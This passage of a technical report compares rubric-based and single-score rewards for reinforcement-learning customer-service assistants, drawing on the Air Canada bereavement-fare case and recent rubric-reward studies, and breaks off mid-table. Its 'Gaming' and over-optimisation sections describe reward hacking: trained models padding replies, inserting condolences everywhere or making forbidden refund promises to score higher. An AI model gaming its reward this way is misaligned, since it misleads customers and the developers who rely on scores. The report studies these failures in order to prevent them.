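# Rubric-based rewards for training assistants with several service objectives

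## What a service assistant must do and how training rewards it

A customer-service assistant is a language model that answers a company's customers in text and, in many deployments, operates the company's software for them. Developers often finish training such a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring rule gives each reply a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A rubric-based reward computes that number from a list of explicit, weighted statements about the reply, such as "expresses sympathy" or "promises a refund that the rules forbid". The older approach uses a second model, trained on people's preferences, to give each reply one overall score.

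A request about a bereavement fare shows why the scoring rule matters. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's rules, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the answer and bought two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how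 the chatbot worked, so the case is evidence about who pays for a wrong promise but provides little evidence about language models.

Most customers would like that answer if it included a line of condolence, but it would still break the rules. A curt refusal follows the rules but treats a grieving person badly. The company wants a reply that offers condolences, explains that the discount does not apply after the flight, and checks the booking for anything the rules do allow, so the reward has to score that reply highest.

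### The aims of a service assistant

Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, split the job into parts that they could score separately. They work at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and drew their test cases from its real service conversations. Three of the parts are the main objectives of training, and a judge marks each from 1 to 5:

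- **Dialogue quality** is how well the assistant talks, by the standard of an expert human agent: grasping what the customer wants, empathy, natural and varied wording, initiative, a conversation that flows.
- **Compliance with the service policy**, meaning the company's written rules for handling customers, includes following the prescribed workflow, staying within the assistant's authority, keeping to required and forbidden wording, and protecting private data.
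- **Correct tool use** concerns the outside functions that the assistant can invoke, such as an account lookup or a transfer to another department. The assistant should call a tool only when the case needs one, pick the right one, and fill in real values instead of invented ones.

A service assistant must also limit business risk, hallucination, cost and delay. Gao and colleagues count four kinds of business risk: admitting the company's liability, claiming a false role or authority, disparaging people or merchants, and "overcommitting", which is promising an outcome, a deadline or an exception that the company cannot guarantee. The Air Canada answer was an overcommitment. Hallucinations are statements that read well but conflict with the facts, with the documents the assistant retrieved, or with how the business works. Delay varies by model. In the ByteDance tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1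 took 37 seconds per reply on average, against about 7 for Qwen3-Max.

A model can do well on one of these aims and badly on another. Among the seven general-purpose models that Gao and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 had the best dialogue quality (3.68) but a business-risk rate of 53.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had lower dialogue quality (3.37) but the best compliance score (3.77) and the lowest risk rate (32.7%). The risk rates overstate everyday failure because they come from 1,000 cases that experts drew from conversations with potential safety problems. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but choosing among these seven by dialogue quality alone would have been a mistake.

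### Learning from a reward

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and draws each one from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce many different replies. In reinforcement learning, the model drafts several replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the better ones more probable. This requires a way to recognise better replies, but no one has to write the ideal reply.

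A program can grade answers in mathematics and code by comparing them with the known result or running tests. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that these checks are reliable because they rely on outcomes a program can verify, which also limits them to tasks that have such outcomes. In service work, a program can check some things, such as whether the assistant called the lookup tool, but not tone or tact.

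Most of the experiments on rubric rewards, including ByteDance's, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For one prompt the method samples a group of $G$ replies, obtains their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes an "advantage" for each reply:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

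Training makes a reply more probable if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above its group's average, and less probable if its advantage is negative. The previous standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically of similar size, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves the memory the second model would need. A cap limits how far one update can usefully shift the probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and Gao and colleagues used groups of 16.

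Advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group. If every reply earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the training signal from that prompt fades. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. For example, rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 give practically the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so one doubtful verdict on a minor point can affect the model's update as much as a broken rule would.

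### From one score to a rubric

GRPO works with any source of rewards. The older source is a single-score reward model, which learns from pairs of replies that people (or another AI) have compared. The usual assumption behind it is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe as standard in this kind of training. In its simplest form, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

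$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean each reply has an even chance of winning, a one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The record shows which reply won but not why. If raters liked the condolences and overlooked the forbidden promise, training raises the scores for both. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where some annotators ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

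Rubric rewards grew out of attempts to write the standard down. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a language model criticise and revise its own replies using roughly ten written principles, then trained it on the revisions. For the reinforcement learning that followed, a model compared pairs of replies under one of the principles, and the researchers trained a single-score reward model on the results. In that stage, the principles therefore affected the assistant only through one opaque number. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, the OpenAI work with the hotline example, did not train a reward model on their rules. Instead, a language model estimated the probability that each statement in a set of narrow statements, such as "contains a short apology", was true of a reply. A weighted sum of these estimates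 was added to an ordinary reward model's helpfulness score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the rubric as the whole reward and generated a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for every medical or science question. By 2026 the approach was in wide use. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) lists applications in science, health care, instruction following and tasks where a model acts as an agent. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to video, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) extends it to agents that write research reports. *EvoRS* (2026) describes some recent methods that rewrite the criteria during training.

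A criterion is one checkable statement about a reply or a tool call, and a rubric is the weighted list of criteria for one task. In their survey, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, ask that criteria be explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. Turning the verdicts into one reward is called aggregation, and the basic rule is a normalised weighted sum. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, write it in a form that allows negative weights:

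$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the reply meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, which is positive for desirable behaviour and negative for undesirable behaviour. The denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a reply that meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable ones scores 1, and a reply that meets only undesirable criteria scores below 0.

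ByteDance's rubrics use weights from 1 to 5 for merits and −1 or −2 for faults. An invented rubric in that style, applied to four possible replies to the bereavement request, gives these results:

| | Condolences, correct refusal, booking checked | Condolences, forbidden promise, booking checked | Curt correct refusal | Condolences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the discount does not apply after travel (+4) | met | – | met | – |
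| Looks up the booking (+4) | met | met | – | – |
| Expresses sympathy (+2) | met | met | – | met |
| Promises a refund that the service policy forbids (−2) | – | met | – | – |
| Rubric reward | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| GRPO advantage | +1.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

The best reply correctly scores highest. But the reply that makes the forbidden promise ties with the curt, accurate refusal and beats the harmless reply that only offers condolences, because a weighted sum lets points for the lookup and the sympathy outweigh the penalty. Training also gives the assistant no direct information about where it went wrong because, as Zhang and colleagues note, every token of a reply receives the same advantage, with no breakdown by criterion.

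Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewording faults as merits ("the response avoids misinformation") and dividing by the sum of all the weights. An empty reply then earns credit for every fault it avoids. Under GRPO the change makes practically no difference, provided the judge's verdict on each reworded item is the opposite of its verdict on the original, because the two versions of the reward differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, and the advantage formula removes both. The choice matters when a developer adds the rubric reward to other rewards, as ByteDance did.

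The sign of a criterion's weight has to match its wording. One of ByteDance's published rubrics gives the criterion "No Guarantees" a weight of −2. If the criterion is read literally, a careful reply that guarantees nothing meets it and loses two points.

A language model, called the judge, reads the request, the reply and the criteria and decides which criteria the reply meets. Wolfe lists the known weaknesses of such judges, including a bias toward long replies, a bias toward their own writing, and poor grading of problems they could not solve themselves. Narrow questions are easier for judges than broad ones, but accuracy still depends heavily on the judge's size. On yes/no statements about refusals and similar behaviour, Mu and colleagues measured 94% accuracy for their largest model and 44% for their smallest.

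For customer service, Gao and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 200 cases and found rank correlations of 0.87 for dialogue quality, 0.89 for compliance and 0.91 for tool use, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. This is good agreement, but it concerns overall marks, not verdicts on single criteria. On a further 5,000 annotated cases, automatic detection was right 91.7% of the time about business risk but only 82.6% of the time about hallucination.

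### Gaming

Any reward only approximates what the company wants, and training will reinforce whatever replies score well, including ones the company doesn't want. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called gaming, or reward hacking. For example, if the sympathy criterion in the rubric above also appeared in rubrics for questions about baggage allowances, the assistant might learn to open every reply with condolences, even answers to those questions.

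This problem predates rubrics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The language models' scores from the large model rose at first and later fell, while their scores from the smaller models kept rising. Aouad and colleagues later studied the same question with a much larger substitute for the raters. They found that the achievable gain grows slowly with more data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the limit on the model's drift isn't what restricts the gain. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by about 40%.

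Explicit criteria do not remove the problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with the standard weighted-sum reward. They used one judge to supply the reward and a stronger one, GPT-5.4, only to check the results. After training, the replies met more of the criteria but were longer, less accurate and contained more unnecessary material. When GPT-5.4 compared whole replies without the rubric, the trained model beat the original model only 10.6% of the time.

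The mix of criteria fairly clearly explains this effect. In Ryu and colleagues' dataset, about 90% of the criteria require something to be present and fewer than 9% require something to be absent, so an extra sentence could earn credit and seldom lost any. Service rubrics may be less likely to reward added length. In Gao and colleagues' three printed examples, 10 of the 34 criteria have negative weights, and several others reward brevity. Ryu and colleagues tested only medical and science questions, so the size of the effect in customer service is unknown.

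## Choosing between a rubric and a single-score reward model

An assistant can learn to game either kind of reward during training, so a developer has to choose between them based on what each one measures and how much it costs.

A single-score reward model takes little compute to run, since it reads the request and the reply only once. It can also learn qualities that nobody has defined, such as not sounding scripted, if raters prefer replies that have them. But it gives no reasons for its scores. If the reply with the forbidden refund promise outscores the correct refusal, the developer cannot tell whether the model failed to detect the broken rule or weighted warmth more heavily. The usual remedy is to collect more comparisons and retrain the reward model.

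With a rubric, the developer can read the verdict on each criterion and change the trade-off between them. In the bereavement example, one edit raises the penalty for the forbidden promise from 2 to 6, which lowers the score of the reply containing that promise from 0.4 to 0, below the curt refusal. However, someone has to write the criteria, a judge has to check them for every reply in training, and a quality missing from the list earns no reward.

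### An early single-score model for compliance

A single-score model can also be trained for just one objective. In *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023) trained one called ComplianceScorer to judge whether an agent's messages carry out the next step of a company's workflow. Their main dataset held about 10,000 conversations between customers and agents, with labels for steps such as verifying identity. They split each conversation into blocks, each running from one action in the company's software to the next. For each step, they paired a block that carried it out with a block from a different step, which required no new ratings. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to score the matching block higher, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

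They then used the scores to train a small dialogue model. A second model simulated the customer, because steps like identity verification take several turns. Three annotators rated 100 outputs from each model compared. Training on the scores raised compliance without making the conversations less coherent.

Min and colleagues took every negative example from a different step, which limits what the score means. ComplianceScorer learned to distinguish an identity check from, say, a refund, but it wasn't trained to distinguish a complete identity check from one in which the agent forgot to ask for the order number.

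General-purpose reward models do badly at judging compliance. *CompliBench* (2026) tested whether such models could mark each turn of a service dialogue as following or violating the company's guidelines. One model caught fewer than half of the violations. Another caught up to 96%, but mostly because it tended to call any turn a violation. No reward model got more than 38% of whole conversations right in any domain, even though some had access to the guideline document.

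### The same judge with and without a rubric

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a rubric by keeping the same judge and changing only what it reads. Gunjal and colleagues did this when training Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge rated each reply from 1 to 10. In the most successful rubric version, it also gave a single rating from 1 to 10, but read the criteria for that question first. The rubric version beat the baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

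The rubrics in that experiment came from reference answers, which the plain rating lacked. A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answers. Using a rubric instead of the plain rating raised the score by about 8 points when neither method had reference answers (from 23.9% to 32.0%) and by about 4 points when both did (from 31.7% to 35.9%).

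The gains probably did not come mainly from a stronger model passing its medical knowledge to a weaker judge through the rubrics, although a stronger model wrote most of them. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics itself, without reference answers, the trained model scored 32.7%, and rubrics by a model with 7 billion parameters gave 31.9%. Having criteria seems to matter more than who wrote them, at least on this test. But the test favoured the rubric-trained models, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The much smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, is consistent with this bias. Gunjal and colleagues also did not compare their rubrics with a trained single-score reward model, or test dialogue or tool use.

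### Rubrics against trained reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of baseline. The researchers took 130,000 requests from real chats and had Qwen2.5-72B write a checklist of weighted yes/no questions for each. The same model scored two replies to each request from 0 to 100 on every item, 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a short program could check an item, they included its result in the average.

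They used the scores to pick the better reply in each pair, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of better and worse replies instead of scoring new ones during training. For the baselines, they picked the better reply with the same 72B judge but no checklist, or with a single-score reward model, either ArmoRM or the larger Skywork.

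| How the better reply was chosen | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks measure whether a reply obeys explicit constraints, and the checklist did better on all of them. The last two measure how often a judge prefers the whole reply to another model's, and Skywork did better on both. Its 8.6-point lead on AlpacaEval shrank to 4.4 after a correction for length, so longer replies explain only part of it. These results suggest that checklists are better for teaching a model to do what the request says, and that a good single-score model is better for teaching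 it what readers like overall. They don't support the survey by Chen and colleagues, which cites this work as evidence that checklists "consistently" beat single-score models.

The checklists were also worse than the single-score models at predicting which reply people prefer, especially on safety, where they were right 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training. The checklists fell short on safety because they came from the user's request. In customer service, a customer who asks for a refund doesn't mention the rule against it, so a service rubric has to draw on the service policy as well as the request.

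Grading the replies took about four days on eight H100 GPUs. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, but made results on FollowBench less consistent.

A developer can also train the judge. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare preferred and rejected replies and write criteria that explain the difference. They kept only the criteria that led to the preferred reply being chosen, and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer and a judge of the same size. Together, these averaged 70.1% on a set of preference benchmarks, against 61.7% for the best 7-billion-parameter rival. The untrained model scored 57.7% when asked to write rubrics and judge by them. The rivals were judges that reason in text, so these figures provide little evidence about single-score models.

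Liu, Xu and colleagues' training results are more relevant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 47.0 on AlpacaEval after DPO with their judge, compared with 44.8 with Skywork, and 79.5 on IFEval. So the weakness on overall appeal may come from the checklists and judge that Viswanathan and colleagues used. But Liu, Xu and colleagues took the Skywork figures from that earlier work. Single-score models had also ranked the medical and science replies in their training data, so their rubrics in those fields partly reflect such models' preferences.

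*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same base model. Its judge lists how two replies differ, writes weighted criteria for that pair and marks each criterion from −2 to 2. On four preference benchmarks, an unmodified Qwen3-8B judge using this method averaged 82.6, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a single-score model built from the same Qwen3-8B with 26 million comparisons, averaged 77.6. The rubric judge scored higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench but lower on the other two, including the one whose replies most resemble those a reward model scores during training (73.5 against 76.4).

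RM-Bench includes pairs in which the better reply is shorter or plainer. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five single-score models it lists scored between 45% and 54% on the benchmark's hardest part, about what guessing would give, while its own rubric-based judge scored 83%. But a judge that writes out its reasoning without a rubric scored 76%, so much of the advantage may come from reasoning before judging. The weakness also isn't inherent to single scores, since a newer single-score model with 8 billion parameters scored 92.8% on RM-Bench as a whole in tests by Jia and colleagues.

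Jia and colleagues also trained a large in-house model with reinforcement learning three times from the same starting point, changing only the reward. The model trained with a single-score reward model averaged 68.4 over five benchmarks. Training with a rubric that scores each reply on its own, the kind this report mostly describes, raised the average to 69.4, and training with the pairwise system raised it to 71.3. Most of these gains come from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model grades writing. Without it, the ordinary rubric and the single-score model are nearly tied (74.4 and 74.6), and the pairwise system is about one point ahead. The single-score model did best by a point on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, which is a hint that it may keep something useful for dialogue quality.

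The judge for the pairwise system ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step's time. Jia and colleagues report that scoring replies in parallel with generating them kept the extra time small, but a developer still has to pay for the GPUs.

### Do rubrics resist over-optimisation?

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat the common claim that explicit criteria are harder to game than a single score, but add that nobody had established whether such criteria reduce over-optimisation. They argue that the drop in quality comes from errors in scoring the best replies.

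It starts from a known result about training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal trained model produces each reply with its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the reward. Now rank the starting model's replies by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose that the reward uses the same scale but puts some replies in the wrong order. Write $q(u)$ for the true rank of the reply that receives reward $u$. The trained model's win rate against the starting model is then

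$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives high-scoring replies nearly all the weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top reply counts about 22,000 times as much as the bottom one. A perfect reward gives a win rate of 90%, and so does a reward that ranks the worse half of the replies backwards. A reward that ranks the better half backwards gives 60%. The trained model ends up equally far from the starting model in all three cases.

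The formula explains why errors near the top are harmful, but it covers only some of the ways a reward can go wrong. It assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, so it can't describe one that rewards length regardless of quality, which is how the medical model in Ryu and colleagues' experiment gained its points.

The model being trained rarely produces excellent replies, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the question alone. It then compared the two highest-scoring replies, revised the rubric to reflect what separated them, and repeated this with further pairs. In one medical example, two replies tied at 18 points out of 20 until the revision added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one met. In customer service, the same procedure might distinguish two polite, correct refusals because only one tells the customer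 about a voucher.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health questions with several rewards and had GPT-4.1 compare the results with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score model, trained on the base model's own replies | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Single-score model, trained on a stronger model's replies | 22.4% | 0.280 |
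| Single-score model, trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one pair of strong replies | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four varied pairs of strong replies | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The unrevised rubric did worse than a single-score model trained on 5,000 comparisons, and only the careful revision put the rubric ahead. Even the revised rubric was far from reliable at judging pairs of good replies. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of them, up from 40.3% before revision, though this measure counts every tie as an error.

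In longer training runs, models trained with the unrevised rubric, or with one revised on a single pair, peaked early and then declined on both measures. The thoroughly revised rubric delayed the decline but did not prevent it. These results show that better rubrics hold up longer than worse ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not train with a single-score model for as long, so we can't conclude that rubrics generally lead to less over-optimisation than single-score models. None of the other comparisons in this section tested that either.

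### How equal the comparisons are

| Comparison | Model that scores | Data | Computing for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, plain rating and rubric | same | same questions | similar, apart from writing the rubrics |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, same judge with and without a checklist | same | same requests | more for the checklist |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, Skywork or ArmoRM and checklist | different | same requests | more for the checklist |
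| Jia and colleagues, preference benchmarks | same base model | different | more for the rubric |
| Jia and colleagues, reinforcement learning | different | same | more for the rubric |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, health questions | different | same questions, but different example replies | different |

A fair test of a rubric against a trained single-score model would give both the same base model, comparison data and budget. Only the first experiment comes close to matching all three, but it compared the rubric with a plain rating from an untrained judge. None of the experiments used customer-service conversations.

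### Rewards that combine the two

Some developers combine a rubric with an overall score, as OpenAI did with its rule-based rewards. The reward in Jia and colleagues' reinforcement learning has a similar form, with the pairwise preference in place of an ordinary reward model:

$$R = s + \gamma \sum_c \phi_c$$

Here $s$ is the preference score. Each $\phi_c$ is +1 if the reply passes a check that a program can run, such as a word limit, and −1 if it fails. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much the checks count.

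Adding scores only works if their scales are comparable. Suppose the correct refusal earns a rubric reward of 1.0 and the forbidden promise earns 0.4, but on an overall rating out of 10 the refusal gets 7 and the promise gets 8 because it sounds kinder. The sums are 8.0 for the refusal and 8.4 for the promise, so training would favour the promise. Multiplying the rubric reward by 5 before adding reverses the order, with 12 for the refusal and 10 for the promise.

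In another design, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating. This design performed best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and Gao and colleagues use it at ByteDance. Their judge gives each reply a whole number from 1 to 5 that covers dialogue quality, compliance and tool use together. The prompt describes the criteria's weights as measures of importance, not points to add up. The rating can therefore reflect a fault that the rubric doesn't list, but the developer can no longer calculate the effect of changing a weight. The scale is also so coarse that in a group of 16 replies, at least four must share a score, so this rating can't help GRPO distinguish between them.

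A developer can also include an overall judgement in the rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues found in early tests that models sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply. They then added one maximum-weight item to every checklist to assess whether the reply addresses the request directly, without needless material and in a suitable tone.

### When to choose which

A rubric is the better starting point for compliance and tool use. The service policy already states most of the criteria, and when a rule changes, the developer can edit one line. With a single-score model, the developer has to find and replace the old comparisons that the change made wrong. A rubric also suits a company that has few comparisons but can obtain good example replies. The company needs time to revise the rubric against those examples, though, since a first draft may do worse than a single-score model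 trained on a few thousand comparisons.

A single-score model makes more sense for dialogue quality if the company has many comparisons from its own conversations and can't describe what its best agents do. It also makes sense if the company can't afford to run a large judge on every reply in training. A company that wants both can use the rubric to score rule-following and tool use and add an overall score for tone, but it should first check on real pairs of replies that a high tone score can't make up for a broken rule.

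## Writing the criteria and choosing what checks them

Companies write service policies to instruct agents, so to train with a rubric, a company has to turn those instructions into criteria that a single reply either meets or does not meet. It then has to decide whether a program or a judge checks replies against them.

### Drafting from the service policy

At ByteDance, a language model writes the first draft of the criteria. Gao and colleagues give it the service policy for the situation and several replies to the same customer message, which come from Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and one of the company's own models. It compares the replies, which vary in quality, and writes 8 to 16 criteria that separate the good from the bad. Each criterion has a title of two to six words, a one-sentence description of the behaviour or error, and a weight. A program discards any criterion with a weight outside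 the permitted values (1 to 5 for desired behaviour, −1 or −2 for faults), and the researchers keep the best combination of criteria so that no single model's habits dominate.

The reference replies help because they contain mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. In one example, a customer asks how many accounts one ID card can verify. All five replies give the correct answer, one account, but one reply also mentions sub-accounts for businesses, another cites a made-up knowledge-base entry, and another pleads for a good rating. The resulting rubric rewards leaving out irrelevant information (+3), with sub-accounts and rating requests as examples, and separately penalizes made-up entry numbers (−2).

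A person still needs to edit these drafts. The same rubric also rewards conciseness (+4) and not expanding on the question (+3), so under a weighted sum a reply could lose 10 points for the remark about sub-accounts, twice the weight of an accurate answer. In another example, the customer's question is outside the assistant's remit, and one criterion (+5) rewards handing the customer over with a tool call instead of answering. Another (−2) penalises replies that contain only a tool call, as two of the reference replies do. Someone at the company has to decide whether the assistant may transfer a customer without saying anything.

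In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) cite an accuracy gap of about 27 points between human-written and model-written rubrics when the same judge applies both. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data, but the figure comes from other researchers.

### How finely to split

Most guidance tells rubric writers to make each criterion atomic, which *From Structure to Validity* (2026) defines as containing exactly one requirement that can fail on its own. The word "and" often suggests that a criterion contains more than one requirement. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a reply to name George Washington as the first US president and mention his two terms. The judge can't give partial credit to a reply that does only one of these, so the rubric writer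 should split the criterion in two.

Mehta and colleagues argue that criteria can be split too far. They aim for the smallest unit that still means something, because smaller pieces can reward replies that look like a correct answer but are wrong. Suppose a customer wants a refund for headphones that arrived 45 days ago, but the policy allows returns for only 30 days. "Explains that the return period has ended" is a meaningful unit. Splitting it into "mentions the 30-day period" and "mentions the delivery date" would let a reply mention both, approve the refund anyway, and earn full credit. One way to catch this is to ask whether meeting a criterion would be worth anything if the rest of the reply were wrong.

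Mehta and colleagues did not test this advice separately from their other practices. Some support comes from medicine, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training with separate credit for each criterion made answers less appropriate. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which text it breaks into claims. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer that sometimes covered only half of the reference. When GPT-4.1 listed the claims in the candidate and checked each one, it recognised 16% of the incomplete answers. When it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each in the candidate, it recognised 87%. The test favours the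 second method, since Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the reference in half, but the reason for the difference applies to service work too. A judge that only checks what a reply contains has no list of what the reply should contain, and criteria from the service policy provide one. To catch a forbidden promise, though, the judge has to check the claims in the reply.

### Wording for intent and for the judge

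Criteria based on a literal reading of a request can reward the wrong thing. Mehta and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. Taken literally, this request would lead to criteria that reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Their criteria writers therefore read several model replies, then restate in their own words what the user wants and why, before writing any criteria.

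In one of ByteDance's examples, a customer asks, "Can you help unban my account?" The rubric rewards guiding the customer to select the penalty record they want to discuss, and penalises wording such as "help unban", because this step of the workflow only covers selecting the record. A rubric author who took the request literally might have rewarded an offer to lift the ban.

A criterion should also give the judge the facts it needs. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes how a vague rubric such as "helpful, factual, and clear" can lead a judge to give high marks to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the real limit for electronics is 30 days. The criterion "States that electronics must come back within 30 days" makes that mistake much less likely. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with a reference judge. Their average agreement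 with it, corrected for chance, was 0.72 on criteria that contained the necessary facts and 0.61 on criteria that relied on the judge's own knowledge, although only 59 of the 5,386 verdicts concerned the second kind.

Advice about wording doesn't always carry over from one judge to another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three example essays to instructions for grading school essays. When the models graded word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's rank agreement with human graders rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

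### Vague requests

A rubric writer can't write specific criteria for a request as open-ended as "explain machine learning", an example from Zhang, Feng and colleagues. The request has too many good replies for the writer to list what each must include, so the writer resorts to vague criteria that judges apply inconsistently.

Simply asking a model to narrow the request creates a different problem. One source request began "Act as a customer support assistant" and concerned an unhappy customer of a film company. The model turned it into a question about what the customer demands in a complaint email, but no email was included. The rubric generator then wrote criteria that rewarded replies for admitting the email was missing. All four sampled replies tried to help instead and failed, so none of the four criteria distinguished between them, and GRPO would have had no training signal.

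*QUBRIC* instead first has four strong models answer the original request. A language model extracts key points from their answers and writes a realistic scenario in which one or two of those points are the correct answer. In the film-company case, the new scenario describes the actual complaint about blurry footage and terrible sound. The generator then compares a strong model's reply with one from the model in training and writes criteria for what the weaker reply lacks. Seven of the nine new criteria distinguished between the four replies.

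Rewriting the requests also affected the results of training. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 71.0 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard before rubric training, 68.6 after rubric training on the original requests, and 76.5 after training on the rewritten ones. It scored 73.6 after training on requests rewritten as scenarios without the key points.

But a company can't adopt this procedure unchanged. One of the seven useful criteria in the film-company case rewards offering a full refund plus compensation for lost revenue. The procedure doesn't check such an offer against a service policy, so the criterion could train an assistant to promise more than the policy allows. For service work, the key points should come from the service policy and the customer's records, not from another model's answers.

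### Fixed criteria and criteria for each case

Some criteria apply to every conversation, such as not inventing order numbers. A company can write these once and validate them thoroughly. Others depend on the facts of the case. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds for a shopping assistant, using 200 test conversations:

| Reward used in training | Average helpfulness | Repeated recommendations | Invented product IDs |
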